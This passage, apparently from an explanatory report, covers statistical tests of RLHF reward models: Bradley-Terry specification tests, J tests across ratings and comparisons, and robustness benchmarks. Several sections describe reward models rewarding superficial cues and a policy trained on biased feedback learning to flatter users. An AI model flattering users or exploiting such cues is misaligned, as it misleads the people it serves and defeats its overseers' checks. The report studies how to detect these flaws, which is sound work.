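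Makur and Singh estimate the π scores from the same data. One way they set the rejection threshold is to simulate many datasets from Bradley-Terry models and take the value that only 5 per cent of the simulated statistics exceed. They prove that, when every pair of items is compared, the smallest deviation from the model that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items and k the number of comparisons per pair. For a fixed number of items, halving that deviation therefore requires four times as many comparisons per pair.

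When they applied the test to results between eight cricket teams from 1999 to 2017, it mostly rejected the model. They attribute the rejections partly to home advantage. The model fitted American football better over a few seasons than over many, probably because a team's strength changes over the years.

Reward models could have both problems. An annotator may favour whichever response appears first, and annotators' standards may drift over a long project. Makur and Singh's test detects an order effect because it counts "i against j" separately from "j against i". It also detects inconsistent triangles. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must equal the chance of the reverse cycle. But in the example with shares of 70, 70 and 75 per cent, the first chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.12, and the second is 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.07.

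A later paper, *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025), extended the test to other noise distributions, including the normal distribution that Thurstone used. Makur and Singh applied it to votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare responses from two AI systems. They used half the votes to estimate the systems' scores and half to compute the statistic, and repeated this with many random splits. About 10 per cent of the statistics exceeded the threshold with only a few AI systems, and about 60 per cent did with 21 systems, against the 5 per cent expected under a correct model. Assuming normal noise instead did not solve the problem.

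This is evidence against giving each chatbot a single score, but it is less informative about reward models. One chatbot may write better code and another better poetry, so their relative strength depends on the prompt. A reward model avoids this problem because it scores each response separately. Makur and Singh also kept track of which response came first, so an order effect could explain some of the deviation. The 60 per cent comes from repeatedly splitting the same votes, so it is a much weaker result than 60 per cent of independent datasets would be.

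### How much data a test needs

Tests of IIA have a poor record. According to Seshadri and Ugander, Luce estimated that a convincing check would take thousands of choices. McFadden and two colleagues proposed the first formal tests in 1977, but these turned out to be biased even in large samples. In an example with 1,000 choices, Hausman and McFadden found that one version of their test rejected a correct model almost exactly as often as it should. But in later simulations by other researchers, the established tests, including Hausman and McFadden's, often rejected IIA when it held, even in extremely large samples, and often failed to detect violations.

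Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) applies to every set of options a person might face, and people could violate it in any of those sets. Seshadri and Ugander prove that any test that can catch every violation of a given size therefore needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of options. Ignoring slower-growing factors, the minimum number of choices doubles with every two extra options.

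If people only choose between pairs, far fewer violations are possible. The minimum sample size is then proportional to n/δ², where n is the number of items and δ is the size of the violation, measured as the largest change it makes to the probability of any event. Halving the violation therefore quadruples the minimum. These are lower limits, so a practical test may need more data. They also assume that the analyst observes choices from every pair of interest, because a test can't detect a violation in a pair that nobody has judged.

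Ordinary preference data fall far short of that condition. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast them with a chatbot leaderboard that compared 130 AI systems more than 1.7 million times, with each system appearing in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare each response with one other response, once, so the data contain no triangles to check and no repeated judgements from which to estimate a share.

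Engineers would have to collect data specifically for the test. Suppose they had 30 annotators judge every pair of responses to 200 prompts, with three responses per prompt, for a total of 18,000 judgements. A violation as large as the one in the 70, 70 and 75 per cent example would be too small to see on any single prompt, where z would average only about 0.85. It would be easy to detect across all 200 prompts, because the squared z-values would add up to about 343 on average, while under a correct model the total would exceed 234 only one time in twenty. With enough judgements, even a trivial violation would be easy to detect, so the engineers would also need to estimate its size.

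A weaker check works with a single judgement per pair. Engineers can fit a logistic regression to held-out choices, using the reward gap and one other variable, such as which response the annotator saw first. If the order helps predict the choice even after accounting for the reward gap, something other than the two rewards is influencing annotators. This check detects only the influences that engineers think to include.

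### When annotators disagree

A pool of annotators can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if each annotator follows it exactly. Suppose three quarters of them favour A over B and B over C, with a reward gap of 2.2 at each step, and the other quarter have the same gaps in reverse. Annotators in the majority choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 99 per cent of the time. For the minority, the figures are 10, 10 and 1 per cent. The pooled shares are 70, 70 and 74 per cent, almost the same as in the example that failed the test.

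A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices would put a gap of about 0.65 between neighbouring responses, which would not match any annotator's preferences. The test would reject the model but could not show why, because a single population with an unusual kind of noise could produce the same shares. To tell these explanations apart, engineers would need several judgements from each annotator to see whether the people who choose C over B also tend to choose B over A.

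Economists often handle such differences with a mixed logit model, which lets tastes vary from person to person. This model still requires assumptions about how tastes vary, and *Specification test on mixed logit models* (Hahn, Hausman and Lustig, 2020) extends the Hausman-McFadden test to check the model.

In work on RLHF, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such unrecorded differences hidden context. They prove that standard preference learning then ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average reward. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer A to B by 3 points, and 45 per cent prefer B by 6. A wins 52.5 per cent of the comparisons, so the fitted reward favours A. But the average annotator's reward is about a point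 higher for B, assuming points are comparable between people. No specification test could detect this discrepancy from choices between A and B, because a single reward gap fits the pooled share perfectly.

### What are people judging?

A model of choice can also be wrong about what annotators base their choices on. Engineers usually assume that people comparing two clips of a robot or a game favour the one with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. In a maze where the player loses 1 point per step until reaching the exit, for example, two clips might both start five steps from the exit and last two steps, with the player walking towards the exit in the first and away from it in the second. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the usual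 model predicts that viewers will split evenly, although most would surely prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues replace the total reward with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. When actions have predictable results,

regret = best total achievable from the start − (reward during the clip + best total achievable from the end)

For the player who approaches the exit, regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. The other player ends up seven steps away, so regret is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. With a difference of 4 in the usual logistic formula, the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of viewers will prefer the first clip.

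Knox and colleagues compared the regret model with the usual model on 1,812 human preferences between clips from a grid-world game. The average penalty per comparison was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the usual model, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model typically gave the viewer's actual choice a probability of about 57 per cent, and the usual model about 54 per cent. The improvement is modest, but the rewards learned with the regret model also tended to produce better policies. Comparing fit shows which model is better, but not whether either is right. Econometricians also have formal tests for rival models, such as the J test.

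An engineer who used the wrong model in the maze could still fit the choices. A reward of 0 for each step towards the exit and −2 for each step away would also predict 98 per cent. But if a shortcut then opened behind the player, this reward would penalise the player for turning round to use it, while the true reward would not.

These results have little bearing on ordinary chatbot comparisons. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models are equivalent when both clips start from the same point and run to the end of the task, and each action has a fixed outcome. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions. The models would differ if annotators compared unfinished work, such as the first ten steps that two AI agents took on a long task.

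### Does only the order matter?

Sun and colleagues question whether engineers need the Bradley-Terry model to be right. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to identify good ones, so any transformation of the true reward that preserves the order is enough. They show that the Bradley-Terry model is one of several methods that aim for this, and propose an ordinary classifier as an alternative. In more than 12,000 training runs, covering six language models and annotations that varied in amount and quality, they found classifiers effective as reward models.

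The argument holds for best-of-N sampling whenever the model ranks the responses correctly. The model that failed the test on shares of 70, 70 and 75 per cent would still pick A every time.

Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between rewards. Changes in a policy's behavior on one prompt carry over to others, so training has to weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others. Suppose that writing shorter replies improves answers to factual questions by 1 point and worsens answers to personal ones by 2, and that the two kinds of question are equally common. The policy should not write shorter replies, because they are worse on average. A reward model that got both directions right but scored the gain as 2 points and the loss as 1 would train the policy to write them.

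A wrong model of choice can also rank responses in the wrong order. In the spelling example, most annotators prefer the blunt reply to either warm one. If each pair has the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives the corrected warm reply a score of 1.38, the blunt reply 0.85 and the misspelt reply 0. The corrected reply comes first because it beats the misspelt one so often. A classifier that scored responses by how often they win would make the same mistake, since the corrected reply wins 72 per cent of its comparisons and the blunt reply 54 per cent.

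The error would barely reduce accuracy. The fitted model would predict 66.0 per cent of the choices correctly, compared with 67.3 per cent for a model with the right order. But with 1,000 choices per pair, the test on three responses would reject the Bradley-Terry model with a z of about 17.

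## Can overidentification tests show whether different kinds of feedback agree on one reward?

The test on three responses was possible because the annotators' choices gave three shares, while the Bradley-Terry model had only two reward gaps to fit them. Whenever there are more conditions than parameters, an overidentification test can check whether one set of parameter values satisfies them all. The conditions can come from different kinds of data. People also show what they value in a response when they rate it, correct it, write their own or act on its advice. If all this feedback reflects one reward, that reward should fit every kind at once.

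### Averages that should be zero

Economists write each condition as an average that would be zero if the model were right. Suppose annotators compare a warm reply with a blunt one. Let y be 1 when an annotator chooses the warm reply and 0 otherwise, and let g be the reward gap. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that

E[y − 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)] = 0

where E is the average over annotators. This is a moment condition. If 73 per cent choose the warm reply, a gap of 1 satisfies it. One condition and one unknown leave nothing to test, but a second condition on the same gap, perhaps from ratings, might leave no value that satisfies both.

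Sample averages are never exactly zero, even when the model is right. The generalised method of moments (GMM), which the economist Lars Peter Hansen introduced in 1982, finds the parameter values that bring them as close to zero as possible. Let m̄(θ) be the list of sample averages at parameter values θ. The estimate minimises

m̄(θ)′ W m̄(θ)

where W is a matrix of weights. If W has entries only on its diagonal, this is a weighted sum of squares. If the model is right, the most precise estimate comes from setting W to S⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the terms in the averages, which gives noisy conditions less weight. The J statistic is the minimised value multiplied by the sample size n:

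J = n m̄(θ̂)′ S⁻¹ m̄(θ̂)

where θ̂ is the estimate. In large samples, if the model is right, J follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of conditions minus the number of parameters. Economists call this the J test or the Sargan-Hansen test, since Denis Sargan had proposed an earlier version in 1958.

The null hypothesis is that some parameter value makes all the averages zero. Sueishi (2022) points out in *A Misuse of Specification Tests* that this is weaker than the hypothesis that the true value does so. If a wrong value satisfies every condition, the test has no power to reject it.

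### Linking each kind of feedback to the reward

To apply the test to a reward model, an engineer has to state how each kind of feedback depends on the reward. Here are simple versions for two responses, A and B:

| Kind of feedback | Assumed link to the reward gap | Extra unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the gap | None, since comparisons set the scale |
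| Ratings | A's average rating exceeds B's by s points per unit of gap | The scale s |
| Corrections | The log-odds that an editor turns B into A rise with the gap and fall with the effort | A scale and the cost of editing |
| Demonstrations | The log-odds that a person writes A instead of B are proportional to the gap | A scale, and how hard each is to write |
| Later behaviour | The log-odds that a user returns are higher after A, in proportion to the gap | A scale, and other reasons for returning |

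Researchers already estimate rewards from some of these sources separately. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) estimates them for language models from demonstrations instead of explicit preferences. The largest application to behaviour Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where researchers estimated a route reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. An overidentification test would require two or more sources that give information about the same responses.

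Suppose engineers use K kinds of feedback to measure the same m reward gaps, and each kind after the first adds one unknown, its scale. They have Km conditions and m + K − 1 unknowns, which leaves (K − 1)(m − 1) restrictions to test. With a single gap there are none, because a suitable scale can reconcile any two positive measurements. Two kinds of feedback on 101 gaps would give 100 restrictions.

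### Two gaps, measured twice

In an invented example, annotators compare and rate two pairs of responses. The comparisons give estimated reward gaps of 1.0 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, while the ratings give 0.6 for both. The four estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.1. There are three unknowns, the two true gaps and one free scale, so the four estimates leave one restriction to test.

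The comparisons imply that the first gap is twice the second, while the ratings imply that the two are equal. Changing the scale would stretch both rating gaps but leave their ratio alone. If one reward lay behind both kinds of feedback, the ratios would match apart from chance, and so the cross-product would be close to zero. Instead it is

1.0 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

An error in any of the four estimates changes the cross-product by that error times the estimate it is paired with. The variance is therefore about 0.1² × (0.6² + 1.0² + 0.6² + 0.5²), or 0.0197, and the standard error is 0.14. This gives a z of about 2.1. A value at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

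GMM gives nearly the same answer. The best-fitting gaps are 0.93 and 0.61, with a scale of 0.75, so the model predicts rating gaps of 0.69 and 0.46. J is 4.7, above the 5 per cent critical value of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. If all the gaps were close to zero, the data would contain little information about the scale, and the chi-square distribution would approximate the distribution of J poorly.

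The rejection does not show which kind of feedback is at fault. The annotators may have judged one pair differently when rating it, or the assumed link may be wrong. For example, if raters scored both of the first two responses near the top of the scale, they would have had too little room to express a large difference.

Fixing the scale in advance would make the test stricter but harder to interpret. If the engineer assumed that a rating point equals one unit of reward, J would be 8.5 with two degrees of freedom, giving a p-value of 0.014. But part of that rejection could come from the choice of units, which has nothing to do with what people value.

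Engineers who want to train one reward model on both kinds of feedback can also use J to see how much the result could depend on the weight they give each. Suppose the two measurements are in the same units, and consider only the first gap. Comparisons put it at 1.0 and ratings at 0.6, so J is 8. Equal weights give an estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.07, but an engineer who accepted a standard error of up to 0.1 could choose weights to get any estimate from 0.6 to 1.0. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, prove that in large samples the width of this range is proportional to √J, provided the model's errors are about as small as the sampling noise. For this reason, they recommend reporting J even in papers that do not use it as a formal test.

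### When both kinds of feedback share a bias

Now suppose that one response in the first pair flatters the user and the designers want candour. The designers' intended gaps are −0.5 for the first pair, where they favour the candid response, and 0.5 for the second. Annotators overvalue flattery by 1.5, so the gaps in their comparisons are 1.0 and 0.5. Ratings have a scale of 0.6.

| | Pair with a flattering response | Other pair |
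|---|---|---|
| Intended gap | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap from comparisons | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gap from ratings with the same bias | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gap from ratings without the bias | −0.3 | 0.3 |

If the ratings have the same bias, the cross-product is 1.0 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. The two kinds of feedback agree perfectly, so J is zero, yet a policy trained on the result would learn to flatter. More data would only make the estimate of this agreement more precise. If the ratings were free of the bias, the cross-product would be 0.45 and z would be about 3.8, so the test would very probably detect the conflict.

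Andrews and colleagues call a model statistically misspecified if no parameter value fits the data, and econometrically misspecified if it is wrong about how the data relate to the quantity of interest. Every statistically misspecified model is also econometrically misspecified, but an econometrically misspecified model can still fit the data. In the flattery example, one reward fits all the feedback but is not the reward the designers wanted.

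Sueishi proves more generally that, when errors in the model are small, those that bias an efficient estimate are always of a separate kind from those that a standard specification test, including Hausman's, can detect. For example, suppose two kinds of feedback measure the same gap in the same units and with equal precision. The efficient estimate is the average of the two measurements, whereas the J test uses their difference. A bias of 0.3 in both makes the average wrong by 0.3 but leaves the difference unchanged. Biases of 0.3 and −0.3 leave the average correct but make the test likely to reject.

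If one of two measurements has a bias of 0.3 and the other has none, their average is wrong by 0.15 and the test may well reject. But biases of 0.15 and −0.15 would produce the same difference between the measurements with no error in the average. Sueishi therefore calls the detection of bias in such cases "merely coincidental".

When an overidentification test finds evidence that two kinds of feedback conflict, an analyst who knows how people produced the feedback can use that knowledge to judge which kind is more likely at fault. For example, if experts with time to check facts rated the responses, and hurried annotators compared them, the analyst would have good reason to suspect the comparisons.

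Engineers should therefore choose kinds of feedback that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Return visits would be a poor check on flattery, since users who enjoy being flattered may come back more often. A later report of how the presentation went would be a better check, although many other things affect how a presentation goes.

### Do ratings and comparisons agree in practice?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 crowd workers rated single responses from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Another group of 13 saw pairs and either picked the better response or called them equal. Four workers judged each item. For 500 pairs, the researchers checked which response had the higher rating and compared that result with the direct verdict.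 They did the same for about 42,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons gave the same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They gave opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and pairwise comparisons disagree about 60 per cent of the time. Most of those disagreements involve a tie, which need not be a contradiction. Raters using whole numbers will often give the same score to two responses that differ slightly, while someone who has to compare them may still pick the better one. Opposite preferences are a more serious problem, and they occurred in about a third of the pairs where neither the human ratings nor the human comparisons were tied.

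Some of this disagreement is noise. When the researchers compared one worker's direct comparisons with the majority verdict of three others doing the same task, the two agreed 62.7 per cent of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. By the same rule, the table implies that people's ratings and comparisons agreed 63 per cent of the time, about as often as people using one kind of feedback agreed with each other. If a single reward lay behind both kinds, we would expect somewhat better agreement, because each verdict in the table pooled three workers and should be less noisy than one worker's. A J test would account for this noise, unlike a simple rate of disagreement.

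The researchers also asked people to rate both responses in a pair side by side. These verdicts differed from those based on separate ratings 58 per cent of the time, even though both used the same 1-to-7 scale. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. In one case, the workers who compared a pair favoured a dense response and found the other dull, while those who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Different workers did the rating and the comparing, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between people.

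The effect on trained reward models is stronger evidence of a systematic difference. Bansal and colleagues fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another to its comparisons, then used each model to pick the best of 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts. People judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared the responses directly, the ratings model raised the win rate by 5.3 points over picking at random, and the comparisons model raised it by 11.2. When people rated the responses instead, the improvements were 5.0 and 4.3 points.

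An engineer who evaluated the two reward models only by comparisons would have concluded that comparisons were much better training data, while an engineer who used only ratings would have seen no real difference. Each win rate has a sampling error of about two points, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. The experiment also covers only two kinds of feedback, and ratings and comparisons are probably more like each other than like corrections or later behaviour.

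### Rewards that fit all the feedback

The J test needs a standard error for each condition, but some feedback provides only an inequality, such as one person's statement that one plan is better than another. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes each piece of feedback by its feasible set, the set of all rewards consistent with it. If a person prefers one sequence of actions to another, the feasible set contains every reward under which the preferred sequence earns at least as much. If 73 per cent of people prefer it and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the set contains only rewards under which it earns about 1 more than the other sequence. If an expert demonstrates a task, the set contains every reward under which no other policy does better than the expert's. An analyst who doubts that the expert is perfect can also include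 rewards under which the demonstration falls short of the best policy by up to some amount t.

The rewards consistent with all the feedback are the intersection of the sets consistent with each kind. If the intersection is empty, no single reward can explain all the feedback, which is the counterpart of a rejection by the J test. Lazzati and Metelli do not test whether the intersection is empty, because they assume that a suitable reward exists.

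Anyone who used the intersection as a test would have to exclude trivial rewards. A reward that gives every action the same score satisfies every "at least as much" condition and makes every policy optimal. It would remain in the intersection even if people preferred A when comparing the two options and B when rating them. The analyst could exclude it by requiring a margin, for example that the preferred option earn at least 0.1 more on a scale from 0 to 1.

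Sampling error creates another difficulty. In the example with two gaps, suppose the analyst replaces each estimate with a range of two standard errors on either side. The comparisons then give a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the first gap and 0.3 to 0.7 for the second, and the ratings give 0.4 to 0.8 for both. Gaps of 0.8 and 0.7 with a scale of 0.7 fit all four ranges, so the intersection is not empty, although the J test rejected. Separate ranges allow several estimates to be near their limits at once, which would rarely happen by chance. The analyst could avoid this by using a joint confidence region for all the estimates.

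Feasible sets also show how much uncertainty about the reward remains when the feedback does agree. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a person, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a road, and generated six pieces of feedback from her, consisting of demonstrations, comparisons of single trips and comparisons of whole policies. Under her true reward, a policy of always steering right scored 0.39 higher than one of always steering left. All six pieces of feedback came from that reward, so they would have passed a test of agreement. But the rewards consistent with all six gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback could not show which policy she preferred.

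Their proposed estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward from the set, as most algorithms do, could be off by 1.64. An analyst could shrink the set by making stricter assumptions, such as that Alice's demonstrations are perfect. But if those assumptions were false, the set might no longer contain the true reward.

### Networks with more weights than conditions

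A reward model can have billions of weights, far more than the conditions an engineer could collect. Subtracting the number of weights from the number of conditions would give negative degrees of freedom, which suggests that the J test has nothing to check.

A network gives each response only one score, however many weights it has. In the example with two pairs, it cannot make the first score gap both twice the second and equal to it. The engineer should therefore count the gaps, not the weights, as unknowns, and the test still has one restriction. The test works only if both kinds of feedback cover the same responses. If annotators compared some responses and rated others, a flexible enough network could fit both sets of data whatever people valued.

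Collecting several kinds of feedback on the same responses, with enough repeats for useful standard errors, would be expensive. A cheaper option is to fit the reward model first, freeze its weights and test it on new feedback. Suppose the frozen model gives reward gaps of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 for three new pairs, and the gaps estimated from new ratings are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.1. With three gaps and one unknown, the scale, the test has two degrees of freedom. The best-fitting scale, 0.66, predicts rating gaps of 0.79, 0.53 and 0.26. J is 12.2, well above the 5% critical value of 5.99, and nearly all of it comes from the third pair.

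With a frozen model, the engineer does not need repeated judgements of each pair. The conditions can be averages over thousands of pairs that annotators have each rated once, for example

E[(rating difference − s × reward gap) × length difference] = 0

If this average were clearly positive, raters would be favoring longer responses more than the reward model predicts. The engineer could write similar conditions for tone, topic or the number of factual errors.

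However, freezing the model changes the null hypothesis from the ordinary J test's, that some reward fits all the feedback, to the narrower one that this particular reward does. A rejection could mean that ratings and comparisons conflict, or that the network had too little training data to estimate the gaps well. The engineer could separate these explanations by running the same test on fresh comparisons. If the frozen model passed there but failed on ratings, a conflict between the two kinds of feedback would be the more likely cause.

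Researchers can also test a few summaries of the reward instead of the whole reward. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show that the simplest reward that fits people's choices is the logarithm of each action's probability. This reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies, even if it is not people's true reward. They also derive standard errors for such differences that remain valid when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the choice probabilities.

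An engineer could use this method to estimate from demonstrations how much better each of several policies is than a baseline. They could then estimate the same differences from comparisons and apply a J test to the two short lists of estimates. The method assumes that people choose according to the logit formula and that the engineer knows how much they discount the future, so the test could also reject because one of these assumptions is false, even if the two kinds of feedback agree on one reward.

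A short search of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no published J test of a reward model. Economists seldom report the test either. Andrews and colleagues examined 36 papers from the *American Economic Review* that used GMM or related methods between 2020 and 2024. Of these, 22 had more conditions than parameters, but only 3 papers reported a J test, while 25 of the 36 showed the mismatch between model and data in a plot or something similar. Engineers could start with a similar plot of the gaps from ratings against the gaps from comparisons. If one reward explained both, the points would lie close to a straight line through zero.

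## How could a reward model be tested on conditions held out from its training?

Engineers can test a frozen reward model on new kinds of feedback and also under new conditions, which a random split does not provide. Economists tested their own models under new conditions when they forecast BART's ridership from existing trips, and school attendance under PROGRESA from families who had received no subsidy.

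In every pair of responses to the mathematics questions in RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark, the right response put its final answer in a box and the wrong one put it under the heading "Answer". If these pairs were split at random into training and test sets, a reward model that only favoured boxes would get every held-out pair right. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and accuracy fell in one case from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent.

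Newer benchmarks also contain superficial cues to the right answer. *UNMASK* (2026) searched automatically for such cues in RewardBench 2. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal identified the right response with 100 per cent precision, but in the instruction-following questions, none of the 95 candidate cues predicted the answer.

### Choosing what to change

In a nonrandom holdout, the conditions should change while the preference being tested stays the same. The Mexican subsidy changed what school cost a family, and Todd and Wolpin assumed that it did not change how much parents valued school. If both had changed, a wrong forecast would not have shown whether the model's estimate of the parents' original preferences was incorrect.

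| Held-out condition | What should stay the same | Another reason a forecast might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from a stronger policy | What annotators count as a good answer | Annotators may be unable to judge the better answers |
| New annotators | The mix of tastes | The new group may want different things |
| New subjects | How much people value accuracy, clarity and so on | People may want more caution from medical advice than from a recipe |
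| Reworded prompts | The request | The new wording may change its meaning |
| Responses altered in one attribute | Everything else about the response | The rewriting may change other things too |

A reward model may do badly on a held-out condition because the model is flawed or because the condition is hard to predict. To tell which, engineers can train a second reward model on data that includes examples of the condition. If the second model does just as badly, the first model's lack of such examples is probably not the problem.

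The training data must also contain some basis for the forecast. Padding is reasonable to hold out because ordinary responses vary in both length and content. If no training response falsely claims an expert's approval, a failed forecast about such claims would reveal a dangerous gap, but not a mistake in what the model had learned. The held-out condition must involve the preference under test, just as economists could not check an estimate of welfare stigma by studying women who had no benefit to claim.

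A change in the source of the responses matters a great deal for RLHF, because training produces a new policy. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested such a change by estimating how features such as length and relevance affected people's ratings in the first turn of a conversation. It then used those weights to predict choices in later turns, where both responses came from the same AI system. The predictions were right for 54.8 per cent of 17,908 pairs, with a standard error of 0.4 points. This is clearly better than chance, but of little use for predicting an individual choice. However, two samples from one system can be very similar, so even a perfect model might not have scored much higher.

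Before testing a reward model on new annotators, engineers have to decide whose preferences it should predict. If they want it to predict those of a whole population, they should hold out all the choices of some annotators, since the model could otherwise gain accuracy by learning the habits of particular people. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes having samples from a common source in both the training and test sets as one of the main ways test data leak.

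If engineers want a reward model to capture one person's preferences, the comparison in *TIGER* (2026) is more useful. Two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, and the team trained a separate reward model for each of them. It then tested whether a researcher's own model predicted their preferences better than models trained on other people's ratings. If the researcher's own model did no better, it would have learned only what the raters had in common.

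### Rewording the question

Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench in 28 ways and tested ten reward models on the altered versions. For example, they added typing errors, put ten quotation marks on either side of a text, and translated sentences into Spanish and back. Most of the changes applied equally to both responses, so the better one should have stayed better. Accuracy fell substantially across the models, sometimes to below 50 per cent. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

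The team also trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same response. It was less accurate than a standard model on the original chat questions (90.5 per cent against 93.6) but more accurate on the altered ones (82.6 per cent against 78.3). An engineer who tested both models only on the original questions would have picked the standard one, even though its accuracy fell further on the altered questions.

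Wu and colleagues assumed that people's rankings would stay the same after these changes, but did not measure whether they did. In one test, they added the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the faulty one. These comments might mislead hurried annotators too. If so, a reward model that was misled could be predicting annotators correctly, although designers would still want it to favour the correct program.

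A change of wording can also weaken a reward model's preference without reversing it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test for this using the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins. Their test has four steps:

1. For each pair, compute the probability before and after the change, and take the difference.
2. Divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, which gives an effect size.
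3. Flip the sign of each difference at random, many times over, and count how often chance alone produces an average loss as extreme as the real one.
4. Reject the reward model only if the loss is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin chosen in advance.

The margin keeps a trivial loss from counting as a failure just because the sample is large. The team tested ten changes on each reward model, so it also adjusted the significance thresholds to limit the expected share of rejections that are false alarms.

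On chat questions, Zang and colleagues count 21 of 26 reward models as failing. Changing the responses harmed performance more than changing the prompts, and performance fell more on chat and safety questions than on mathematics and code. Translating the responses into another language had some of the largest effects, but some loss of confidence may be appropriate there, because a user who cannot read either translation has little reason to prefer one. Spelling errors in a prompt are a clearer test because people can usually still tell what the user wants.

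*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found a similar problem in robotics, where rewording an instruction could change how a model scored the same recorded movement. Engineers need to measure both accuracy and stability, because some models were accurate on average but unstable, while others were consistently wrong.

### Forecasting the effect of padding

Predicting the effect of changing one attribute of a response is the closest equivalent to forecasting the effect of a subsidy. Suppose engineers want to test whether a reward model predicts how people react to padding. They take a set of new prompts, each with an answer and a rival answer from another source. Annotators randomly assigned to the control arm choose between the original answer and its rival, while those assigned to the treatment arm choose between a padded version of the answer and the same rival. The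 engineers then use the frozen reward model to compute a win probability for each pair and average these within each arm.

In this invented example, each arm has 1,000 choices:

| | Original answer wins | Padded answer wins | Effect of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 50% | 46% | −4 points |
| Reward model's forecast | 50% | 61% | +11 points |

The standard error of the measured effect is

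√(0.50 × 0.50/1,000 + 0.46 × 0.54/1,000) = 0.022

or about 2.2 points. The forecast is wrong by 15 points, which is 6.7 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If all the pairs were alike, padding would raise the model's score by 0.45, while people's choices imply a fall of 0.16.

The evidence that people dislike padding is weaker. The measured effect is 1.8 standard errors below zero, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, from −8.4 to 0.4 points, includes zero. The engineers can reject the forecast without knowing whether people dislike padding. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of −4 points, they would need about 2,400 choices per arm.

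The control arm is essential. If a reward model forecast 35 per cent for the original answer and 46 per cent for the padded one, its forecast for the padded answer would be exactly right, but its estimate of the effect of padding would be off by 15 points. The Mexican school model had a smaller error of this kind for boys.

The standard error also assumes that the choices are independent. If each arm had its own 50 prompts, with 20 choices on each, and choices on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise to 3.8 points. Using the same prompts in both arms would remove much of this extra error, because an unusually easy or hard prompt would affect both.

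Engineers could instead ask annotators to choose directly between the original and padded versions. This needs fewer choices, but it can exaggerate how much padding matters. Like the spelling mistake in the earlier example, padding may stand out when the answers are otherwise identical but matter much less when they differ in substance.

### Changing one thing at a time

Someone has to write the padded answers, and a language model asked to lengthen a text may also correct its spelling or make it more polite. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, devised a way to cancel such side effects by rewriting twice. Starting from a short response, they ask a language model for a long version, then ask it to shorten that version again. The estimated effect of length is

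reward of the long version − reward of the version made long and then short again

The language model has now rewritten both versions, so both should have its spelling and politeness. Comparing the long version with the original would mix the effects of spelling and politeness with the effect of length.

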